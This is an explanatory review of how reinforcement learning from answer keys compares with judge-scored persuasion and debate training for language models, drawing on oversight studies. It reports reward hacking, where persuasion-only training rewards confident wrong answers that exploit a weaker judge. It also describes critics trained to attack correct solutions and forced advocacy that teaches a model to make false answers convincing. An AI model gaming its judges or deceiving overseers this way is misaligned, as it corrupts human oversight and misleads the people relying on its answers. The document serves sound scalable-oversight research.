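# Training a model to answer correctly and training it to argue for correct answers against an opponent

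## What does each kind of training reward?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text. Much of the later training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, and a program, a person or another model scores them. The training procedure then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model becomes good at therefore depends heavily on where the scores come from.

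For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. Many questions have no answer key, so a judge, either a person or another model, has to score the answer. A judge who knows less than the model may be persuaded by a bad argument. In 2018 three researchers proposed a method called debate, in which an opponent tries to show the judge what is wrong with the model's answer, and training rewards each side for winning. Researchers don't yet know whether a model that has learned to answer correctly can also argue well in front of such a judge, or whether learning to win arguments improves a model's answers. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

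### How reinforcement learning changes a model

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Because the model draws its tokens at random, the responses to one question differ, and some reach the right answer while others reach a wrong one. A rule-based program scored each response by comparing its final answer with the known one and checking that it followed a required format. The procedure then adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the better-scoring responses more likely and the others less likely. The model had no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. Over 10,400 steps, its average accuracy on the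 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A raw score is of little use until the procedure has something to compare it with. On an easy question nearly every response earns a 1, and on a hard one nearly every response earns a 0. Older methods dealt with this by training a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the score that a response should expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average score of several responses to the same question as the point of comparison. For a response with score r, the method computes an "advantage":

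A = (r − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

*COPO* (2025), a later variant of the method, explains that training makes responses above the group average more likely and responses below it less likely. Suppose that 4 of 16 responses are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each right response is strongly reinforced because right responses are rare in this group. Two other terms in the formula prevent abrupt changes during training. One limits how much credit a single update can give for changing a response's probability, and the other penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy.

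In the basic version of this calculation, every token of a response receives the same advantage, so if the model reasons badly and then guesses right, the update reinforces the bad reasoning along with the guess. When all responses in a group earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) reports that this weakness is most evident on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

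The same machinery works with almost any score. A developer can replace the answer key with a judge's opinion and leave the rest alone.

### The three rewards

Let q be a question, x a response to it and c a critique of that response.

Answer-correctness training gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer matches a known correct answer, and 0 otherwise. Papers usually call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from this reward and from an equally weighted one for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. Guo and his co-workers deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained. The model's reasoning became long and effective, but it was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response.

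Persuasion-only training replaces the answer key with a judge. The judge reads the question and the response, and the reward is J(q, x), the probability that the judge accepts the response as correct. Researchers call this consultancy, or single-player RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) when the judge is itself a model. Experimenters have to estimate this probability. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked a smaller model for its verdict eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes gave a reward of 0.75. The judge could not see the model's private reasoning, only the solution it presented. The judge also stayed the same throughout training, so a given response received about the same reward at the end as at the beginning.

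Debate training adds a second player, the critic. The proposer writes a response x to the question q, the critic reads both and writes a critique c, and the judge votes after reading all three. The proposer receives J(q, x, c), its share of the votes, and the critic receives 1 − J(q, x, c), so each player gains only what the other loses. If the proposer wins six of eight votes, the critic gets 0.25. Some versions let the proposer reply before the judge votes. The reward for a given response is no longer stable, because it falls as the critic gets better at finding flaws.

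Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both proposer and critic, using a different prompt for each role. They trained both roles at once, with about half of each batch going to the proposer's turn and half to the critic's. To train a turn, they held the earlier part of the exchange fixed and sampled several alternatives from that point on, so each critique was compared with other critiques of the same solution.

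The critic earns more reward whenever the judge rejects the response, whether or not the response was correct. In some runs, Kenton's group prompted the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and in others they told it to attack. Because of the reward, the critic behaved in the same adversarial way under both prompts after training.

### Where debate comes from

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems on questions that people cannot check directly. They start by distinguishing three levels of difficulty. At the first, a person can demonstrate the task, and a system can learn by imitation. At the second, the person cannot do the task but can recognise a good result, which is enough for ordinary reinforcement learning. At the third, answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice.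 A system could learn to point out those flaws, but a claimed flaw may itself be false, and then someone has to point that out too.

In their notation, H is the human judge. H(q) means the judge answers the question q unaided, H(q, x) means the judge checks an answer x, and H(q, x, y) means the judge checks x after hearing an opponent's reply y. H(q, x) corresponds to the persuasion-only reward J(q, x), and H(q, x, y) corresponds to the debate reward J(q, x, c).

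"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. At each point, a listener might have thought the question was settled and been wrong, because a relevant fact was still missing.

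In the original form of debate, both players see the question and state an answer, then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. A human then decides who said the most true and useful things, and each player tries to maximise its chance of winning. The players may choose the same answer, whereas many later experiments assign the sides. The version with one proposer and one critic is a simplification. The scheme depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and his co-authors say that only experiment can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

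"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these games, the lying player had to name its false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest player won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games and 59.7% of the four-pixel games. A search procedure picked the moves and neither player learned anything, so the experiment doesn't show how training on the game would affect a model.

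That difference matters because the proposal is about training. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the model can simply give its answer without a debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) also has models practise against each other while human raters supply the judgements that the verifier asks for. The human time required is then measured by the number of those requests.

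A different technique is also called debate. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* mentions a 2023 paper in which several copies of a model discussed a question until they converged on an answer, which made them right more often. This discussion happens while the model is answering, with no judge to convince and no change to the model's weights. Its benefit is also disputed. Kenton's group cites work by Huang and others which found that, for reasoning, such discussion does no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses. Whether or not it helps, we can learn very little from it about what debate training would teach.

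### One question, four responses

An invented example shows how the three rewards differ. Suppose a model writes four responses to one mathematics question, and whenever a response has a flaw, the critic's objections to it are sound. The table gives each reward, with its distance from the group average in parentheses, rounded to two decimals.

| Response (invented) | Answer-correctness reward | Persuasion-only reward | Debate reward |
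|---|---|---|---|
| Right and terse | 1 (+0.50) | 0.40 (−0.18) | 0.30 (−0.04) |
| Right and well explained | 1 (+0.50) | 0.80 (+0.23) | 0.75 (+0.41) |
| Wrong and confident | 0 (−0.50) | 0.90 (+0.33) | 0.20 (−0.14) |
| Wrong and sloppy | 0 (−0.50) | 0.20 (−0.38) | 0.10 (−0.24) |
| Group average | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

The correctness reward gives the two right responses the same score, and the update makes both more likely. This training therefore neither teaches the model to explain itself nor discourages it from doing so. The model could drift towards terse solutions or well-explained ones without any change in its score.

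When the judge's score is the only reward, the confident wrong response scores highest, so the update reinforces it most. The terse correct response scores below the average, so the update makes it less likely. A model trained for long on such groups would learn to sound confident and to answer this question incorrectly.

A sound critique lowers the confident wrong response from 0.90 to 0.20, while the well-explained correct response loses only 0.05 and is now the only one above average. The terse correct response is still slightly below average, because a judge who cannot follow a solution has little basis for rejecting an objection to it. Debate therefore rewards a correct response only when the judge can still accept it after hearing the other side.

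All of this assumes that the critic is sound. A sound critic earns only 0.25 against the well-explained solution. If the critic instead raised a false objection that the judge believed, and the judge's acceptance dropped from 0.75 to 0.10, the critic would earn 0.90 and the best of the four responses would rank level with the worst. The definition of the reward allows this, and how often it happens depends on the judge and the critic.

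### Why not simply use the answer key?

Developers should generally use an answer key where one exists, as Kenton's group also say, but many tasks lack one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that verifiable rewards apply only where someone can check the output objectively, and that even there they usually capture a narrow notion of quality. Guo and colleagues found no dependable rule for scoring tasks such as writing. Where they used learned reward models instead, longer training risked teaching the model to exploit them, so in the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1 they confined that kind of reward to the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

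Debate is meant for tasks whose answers nobody can verify. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and questions that involve value judgements. But testing whether debate training works requires knowing which answers were right. Their experiment, like most of its kind, therefore used mathematics problems with known answers. They kept the answers out of the debate reward and used them only to measure the results and to train a separate model, rewarded for correctness, for comparison. They say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to domains where the answers can't be verified.

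Developers already train models for correctness wherever they have answer keys. If that training also made models good at arguing for true answers, developers could hold debates on questions without answer keys after little debate training. Otherwise, they have to train the arguing separately, in front of a judge who can make mistakes.

### Three ways to keep score

Studies of these methods measure success in several ways. Answer accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's final answer is correct. Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge's verdict is correct. A player's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge sides with that player.

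In the invented example, these measures can differ widely. If persuasion-only training ended with the model always writing the confident wrong response, the judge would accept it 90% of the time, so answer accuracy would be zero and judge accuracy 10%. If debate training settled on the well-explained right response, answer accuracy would be 100%, while the proposer's win rate and the judge's accuracy would both be 75%. If the critic then got better at misleading the judge and acceptance fell to 50%, judge accuracy would also fall to 50%, but answer accuracy would stay at 100%. A model that learned to write terse right responses through correctness training would also have 100% answer accuracy, but an unaided judge would accept its responses only 40% of the time.

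Another weakness of judge accuracy is that if nine in ten answers are right, a judge who accepts everything scores 90% without telling right from wrong. Kenton's group therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for correct and incorrect verdicts on both right and wrong answers. It is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated to it. The group treat a fall in this coefficient during training as the sign of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In their three persuasion-only runs, the reward kept rising while the coefficient fell and answer accuracy declined after an early peak.

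The win rate is harder still to interpret when a model trains against itself. If proposer and critic improve at the same pace, the win rate stays flat, as it does when neither is learning. To tell these cases apart, Kenton and colleagues saved copies of the model during a debate run and matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Later proposers beat the same critic more often until about 40% of the way through the run, and later critics did better against the same proposer for roughly the first quarter. After that, neither side improved consistently.

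## Which abilities do answering and arguing share?

Suppose a proposer is asked to solve √(x + 6) = x. It squares both sides, gets x² − x − 6 = 0, and answers that x is 3 or −2, though only 3 is correct. A critic who knows this may still need to do more to win the debate.

Arguing about the equation draws on six abilities. The first is finding the answer, 3. The second is telling a right answer from a wrong one, which doesn't require knowing what went wrong, since anyone who has solved the equation separately can see that the proposer's answer differs. The third is locating the error, which requires more because the critic has to notice that squaring both sides introduced a false solution. The fourth is explaining the error in a form that a weaker reader can check, such as substituting −2 into the equation and getting 2 = −2. The fifth is predicting what the judge will accept, since a judge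 who is shaky on algebra may follow the substitution but not a general remark about squaring. The sixth is rebutting the proposer's replies. If the proposer says that −2 is also a square root of 4, the critic has to point out that the sign √ means the non-negative root.

The three rewards affect these abilities differently. The table is based on the rewards' definitions, and what a model learns in practice may differ.

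| Ability | Answer-correctness reward | Persuasion-only reward | Debate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | Required | Helps if the judge favours right answers | Required of the proposer if the critic and judge can expose wrong answers |
| Telling right from wrong | Helps incidentally | Helps if the judge favours right answers | Helps both players |
| Locating the error | Helps incidentally | Helps incidentally | Required of the critic if the judge checks its claims |
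| Explaining to a weaker reader | Ignored | Required if the judge has to follow the solution | Required of both players if the judge has to follow them |
| Predicting what the judge will accept | Ignored | Required | Required of both players |
| Rebutting | Ignored | Ignored | Required where players can reply |

Training a model to answer correctly may also make it better at spotting errors, because a model that finds and fixes mistakes in its drafts during its private reasoning will earn more reward. But the model practises only on its own drafts, and it never has to explain a flaw in a way that others could follow.

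In debate training, knowing whether the solution is wrong helps the critic, because a real flaw is easier to demonstrate than an invented one if the judge checks.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong and saying why

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) proposed a way to measure some of these abilities on a common scale. They trained models to imitate human examples of several tasks, including answering a question, stating whether an answer contains a flaw, and describing the flaw in a critique. The same model learned all the tasks together, so differences in performance between tasks could not come from differences in knowledge between models.

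They compared three quantities:

- G, for generating, is the average quality of a single answer.
- D, for discriminating, is the quality of the better of two answers when the model itself picks the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- C, for critiquing, is the quality of the better of two answers when the model writes a critique of each and a person picks the answer whose critique is less serious. An invalid critique counts as the least serious.

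The gaps are the differences between these quantities. If D is greater than G, the model can recognise some of its own poor answers. If C is greater than G, its critiques are good enough to help a person choose between its answers. Saunders and colleagues were most interested in D − C, which is positive when the model recognises poor answers more reliably than it can show a person why they are poor.

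D and C were both greater than G except where a model couldn't do the task at all. D − C was positive for summaries that focus on one aspect of a text and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. On the summaries, D − C stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest.

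To measure C, a person or a program checked each critique, so the model could guess at a flaw and get credit if the guess was right, while the discriminator had no such help. Saunders and colleagues suspected that this difference caused the negative gaps but didn't test it. A negative gap therefore doesn't show that a model can explain more than it knows.

A positive gap can also have more than one cause. The model may have noticed a flaw that it can't put into words, or it may have relied on a clue unrelated to any particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator could recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries are often poor, and mark a summary down without having found anything wrong with it. Such a model would classify answers well but couldn't tell a judge what was wrong with the bad ones.

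OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary of the same research, emphasises that larger models improved more at writing critiques than at writing summaries. This is compatible with a constant gap between D and C, because critiquing can improve faster than generating without improving faster than discriminating. Despite the gap, the critiques helped people find flaws deliberately hidden in summaries. People found these flaws 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them.

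The team used no reinforcement learning, and said they didn't know whether the trends would hold if it were used to train both answers and critiques. In a passage they labelled highly speculative, they warned that if a model's answers improve faster than its critiques, people who rely on those critiques will miss some bad answers. Training on those people's judgements would then favour answers that only look good. Training a model to answer correctly could produce this imbalance, because it rewards better answers but doesn't directly reward critiques.

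### When does a critic help a judge?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested what a critic contributes when the judge can see the whole problem. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and producing the exact output grid for a new case. In each of five pairings, a stronger model debated and a weaker one judged.

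In the one-sided condition, the proposer gave an answer and argued for it without an opponent. The debate condition showed the judge the same initial answer but added a critic, which said whether it agreed and argued for its view. The critic had no assigned side and got no reward for objecting, so it was more of a second checker than the critic in debate training is.

The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of answers deserving the verdict that received it. A judge who approves every answer gets a low macro-F1 (about 0.41 if 70% of the answers are right), just as it gets a low Matthews coefficient. The last column below shows how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1, where one point is 0.01, with 95% confidence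 intervals in parentheses.

| Debater / judge | Task | Debater's solo solve rate | Judge's solo solve rate | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
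| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings. In the other two, the study was too small to reliably detect a gain of less than about 3 to 5 points. The judge's plain error rate fell by 7 to 11 points in the three pairings where debate helped and by about 1 point in the others. The judge also endorsed wrong answers less often in those three pairings.

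Elasky and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which pairings of critic and judge benefit from debate. They treated the critic's agreement or disagreement with the proposed answer as a verdict on whether it was correct, and compared the macro-F1 of those verdicts with the judge's when the judge saw only the answer. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic classified answers better than the judge. In the smaller Qwen pairing it was ahead by only 0.7 points, and in the gpt-oss pairing it was slightly behind, so the critic had little to add in either.

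The judge's own problem-solving ability didn't predict whether it benefited from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and benefited greatly, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and didn't benefit. But these are different tasks, and within programming, the only judge that benefited was also the best solver of the three. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the critic's margin from general differences in capability.

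They also rejected the gap between solving and verifying as a predictor. Every debater was better at verifying answers than at producing them (76–91% accuracy as a critic, against solo solve rates of 60–74%), yet two of the five critics didn't help. However, based on the paper's counts of critic errors, the gap was about 11 and 12 points in the two pairings without a gain and between 16 and 28 points in the three with one. A cut-off between 12 and 16 points would therefore separate the two groups as well as the critic's margin over the judge does, and five cases are too few to choose between the two explanations.

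A further experiment better supports the importance of the critic's margin, because it changed the judge but kept the arguments the same. Elasky and colleagues reused the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had served as the critic. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 on one-sided arguments but only from 0.833 to 0.837 on debates. This cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 3.3, which means the stronger judge could do most of the critic's work itself.

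The size of debate's advantage also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and devise its own checks. With a simpler prompt, the 35B judge did better on one-sided arguments, and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more robust estimate for this pairing.

### Does the judge check what the critic says?

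A critic can recognize that an answer is wrong and locate the error, yet still lose if the judge doesn't accept its argument. In one programming problem, the proposer's program gave the wrong output when the input was 0. The critic pointed to this case, although it misreported what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, described the program as having a special rule for 0, which it didn't, and approved the answer with a stated confidence of 0.99.

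In the larger Qwen pairing, a program was meant to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The critic objected that the program accepted totals that no such tree could have. Without the critic, the judge had mostly rechecked the examples in the problem and approved the program. After reading the objection, the judge made up a small test case, found that the program's tree had the wrong total, and rejected the answer.

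Elasky and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus, review transcripts to measure how often judges did their own checking before reaching a correct verdict. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, the rate was between 78% and 100% in every condition. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of reviewed cases after one-sided arguments but only 31% after debates. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. No person verified these labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for sampling error to explain.

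In the same study, rebutting added almost nothing to the judge's accuracy. When Elasky and colleagues kept only the answer and the critic's opening statement, the judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. More advocacy for the proposer's side didn't replace the critic. With two consultants, each defending its own answer, the judge's macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points in the larger Qwen pairing, which was within the margin of error, and fell by 5.6 points in the smaller one.

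This study didn't train any models, so it shows which existing abilities made a critic useful to a judge, but not whether training a model to answer correctly would produce those abilities. Rebuttals may also be more useful during training than they were here, since a proposer trained with rebuttals might learn to write different answers.

### Training a critic to know and training a critic to convince

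Kenton and colleagues trained critics and tried to separate the critics' knowledge from their ability to convince. In the main comparison of debate with persuasion-only training, the critic's reward levelled off early. To test whether the model could do better, they froze the proposer, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and trained only the critic, using the true labels they had kept out of the debate reward.

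The critic was trained with one of two rewards. B-judge rewarded it for correctly stating whether the proposer's solution was right. B-convince rewarded it for getting the fixed judge to reach the correct verdict. Unlike the critic in ordinary debate training, the B-convince critic had to defend right solutions as well as refute wrong ones.

The B-judge critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including solutions to problems it had not trained on. The B-convince critic also improved, but slowly. The B-judge result rules out the explanation that progress was slow because the model was incapable of telling right solutions from wrong ones. One reading is that knowing whether a solution is right is a separate skill from convincing others, and that the model readily learned to know but struggled to convince.

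Kenton and colleagues offer two other explanations. The judge may have been too noisy to give the critic a clear signal, or too resistant to changing its initial assessment. They did not settle on a cause or analyse the critiques in detail.

Noise in the reward could slow learning. In an invented example, a poor critique leads the judge to the true verdict 60% of the time and a good one 70% of the time. If the reward is the share of eight votes, as in the group's main experiment, the good critique scores 0.10 higher on average. But chance alone gives that share a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the worse critique will often score higher. For the B-judge critic, a right classification always scores higher than a wrong one, so it would learn faster even if the two skills were equally easy.

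A judge that reached the same verdict whatever the critic wrote would cause a different problem. Good and bad critiques of the same solution would earn the same reward, so training would not reinforce one over the other, and the reward curve would be flat even for a critic that already argued perfectly.

The instructions in Kenton's study may have contributed to this. The standard judge prompt includes a warning that the critic is instructed to find flaws even in correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues list no separate judge prompt for the B-convince experiment. If they used the standard one, the judge had a reason to discount true objections.

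The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, so even when a critic exposes a real flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues point out that this makes verification much harder than finding a local error.

The two reward curves are not directly comparable, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The B-judge critic can reach the maximum reward by classifying every solution correctly, while the B-convince critic's maximum depends on how far the judge can be persuaded. The B-convince critic also had to use a single score to learn both which solutions were right and how to convey that to the judge, so slow progress could reflect difficulty with either. A fairer test would tell the critic the true label from the start and compare its critiques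 with an expert's. If the expert's critiques also failed to persuade the judge, the judge would be the obstacle.

Results from Elasky's group suggest that the gap between knowing the right answer and convincing a judge of it depends heavily on the judge. In their three successful pairings, the critics had no debate training, yet the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic came within 3 points of the critic's own. The judges therefore gained nearly all of the critics' advantage in telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A judge that simply copied the critic would produce the same match, but the transcript reviews suggest that these judges did check for themselves. With the gpt-oss judge, even a critic that had found a real counterexample could fail. The slow progress of the B-convince critic is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked a separate persuasion skill, because a judge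 that seldom responds to good arguments could have produced the same curve.

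## What changes when the model is told which side to argue?

In the training runs described so far, the proposer gave its own answer and then defended it. Many debate experiments instead start with two candidate answers and assign each player one to defend. For the equation √(x + 6) = x, one player would argue for 3 and the other for −2, regardless of which answer either would have given on its own.

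*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a version of debate that others have since followed. Two debaters argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and a judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. For comparison, a single consultant argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used the same design, with people judging factual claims about COVID-19 and the climate.

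Debate training usually assigns sides at random, so a model that plays both roles spends half its practice defending false answers. A developer with an answer key could avoid this by training the model only on the true side, but something else, such as a frozen copy of the model, would have to defend the false one. In open-choice debate, the proposer picks its own answer, so it first has to find one worth defending.

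| Design | Answer key needed for training? | What the model practises | Can the reward favour right answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides assigned at random | No | Finding evidence, explaining and rebutting, for true and false answers alike | No |
| Only the true side assigned | Yes | The same skills, for true answers only | No, because the model receives the answer |
| Open choice | No | Finding an answer that will survive criticism, then defending it | Yes, if right answers are easier to defend |

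### Where the answer enters the reward

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong candidate answer. Let p be the probability that the model chooses the right one. Let w_R be its chance of winning when it defends the right answer, and w_W its chance when it defends the wrong one. In open-choice debate, the proposer's expected reward is

p × w_R + (1 − p) × w_W

If w_R is 0.7 and w_W is 0.4, a model that chooses the right answer 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.58. At 90%, the expected reward is 0.67, so training pushes the model to choose the right answer more often. How strongly it does so depends on the difference between w_R and w_W. If the two are equal, the reward doesn't favour either answer, and if the wrong answer is easier to defend, training makes the model's answers worse.

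When a coin toss assigns the sides, the expected reward is ½ × w_R + ½ × w_W, which does not depend on p, the model's own choice of answer. The model can increase its reward by arguing better for either answer, but not by choosing the correct answer more often. GRPO would compare defences of the same assigned answer with each other, never a defence of 3 with a defence of −2. Training only on the true side also removes p, since the reward is then just w_R.

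Answer accuracy might still improve through transfer, since a model that has practised searching long texts for evidence might also become better at answering questions about them. The reward would not select for this improvement.

### Anthropic's 2023 experiments

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train debaters with reinforcement learning, using assigned sides. The experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, cut down to two answers per question. The debater, a version of Anthropic's Claude 2, could read the passage, but the judge could not. The same model argued for both answers, writing each argument without seeing the other. A program checked which quotations really came from the passage, and the judge was told to trust only those.

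The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If the judge scored answer A at 2 and answer B at 0.5, the argument for A earned 1.5 and the argument for B earned −1.5, whichever answer was correct. In a second experiment, Radhakrishnan also trained the judge using the correct answers.

Debaters from later in training generally won more often than earlier ones. The judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Because each accuracy figure pools debates by the whole range of debaters, the rise reflects the judge's training, not the debater's. Stronger debaters had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy. Radhakrishnan did not report how often the debater would have answered correctly on its own, and the reward gave no incentive to improve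 that accuracy. In 2024, Arnesen and others also trained debaters to argue assigned sides of QuALITY questions.

### Why researchers assign sides

Assigning sides guarantees that the players disagree. One group that trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026 found that two proposers who were free to offer their own solutions often offered essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued about superficial details. The group got real disagreement more easily with one proposer and one critic, roles that conflict without requiring either player to defend a particular answer.

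Assigned sides also allow a direct test of whether truth has an advantage, because the same model can argue for both answers with the same information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran this test with five debaters. They rated each one twice on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, once for its debates on the right side and once for those on the wrong side. On this scale, a player with a lead of d points wins with probability

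1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. All five debaters had higher ratings when they defended the right answer. On tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's strength.

The models' earlier training makes this test harder to interpret. Developers had already trained them to be honest, among other things, and Kenton and colleagues point out that this may have made them worse at defending false answers. A model trained to win from either side might lose that disadvantage.

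Assigning the consultant's side at random also exposes a judge who always agrees with the consultant, since such a judge scores only 50%. When the consultant argued for its preferred answer in the 2024 study, the same judge would have scored 84% on the text questions where the consultant had no private information.

### What forced advocacy costs

The obvious drawback of assigning sides is that the model practices making false answers convincing. In Radhakrishnan's experiments, training reinforced whichever argument the judge preferred, and the judge was wrong on roughly a quarter of the held-out questions. If it erred about as often during training, in about one debate in four the update reinforced the argument for the wrong answer and discouraged the argument for the right one. Learning the best case for a false answer might also help the model refute it. But the same weights produce both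 arguments, so the model cannot learn to refute false answers this way without also learning to deceive.

Forced advocacy also makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. Suppose a judge accepts a consultant's answer 80% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong, so the judge is correct in only 30% of the cases where the consultant is wrong. If a coin toss picks the consultant's side, the judge's accuracy is the average of 80% and 30%, or 55%. If the consultant chooses its own side and is right 84% of the time, the same judge's accuracy is 72%. A debate protocol with 65% accuracy would therefore look better than consultancy when sides are assigned, but worse when the consultant chooses.

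In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task they tried, but they say that the consultant's 50% chance of having to defend a wrong answer probably made consultancy easy to beat. Compared with a judge who answered alone, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it helped little or not at all.

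They then compared consultancy and debate when the model argues for the answer it prefers. Judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, judges were much better at noticing when the proposer was wrong, but they also rejected right answers somewhat more often. On the tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with the consultant, which was right 88% of the time and so was usually worth trusting.

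Judge accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which design would train better answers. If the judge believes right and wrong answers equally often, w_R and w_W are the same, and persuasion-only training does not favour the right answer. Debate opened the gap between the two that such training would need. But this is a prediction from prompted models. For this comparison, Kenton's group reused the assigned-side debates, selecting those in which a player's assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. No model chose an answer in order to win, so the comparison cannot show what a model would choose after being rewarded for winning.

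### When a model argues against its own belief

A debater on the false side of a question may believe that its side is right, in which case it isn't lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied belief separately from truth by using questions with no agreed answer. They collected 300, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

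The researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any that a model answered inconsistently, leaving 145. The models debated one another, sometimes arguing for their measured beliefs and sometimes against them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged the debates. They did not update any model's weights.

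All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. This was true whether the debaters spoke simultaneously or took turns, although the judge usually favoured the second speaker when they took turns. Consultants also won more often when they argued for what they believed.

The quality ratings, however, favored the side the model didn't believe. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, and it rated the ones against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Those arguments were also slightly more likely to attack the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with people, for whom lying takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they say it's unclear whether this applies to language models.

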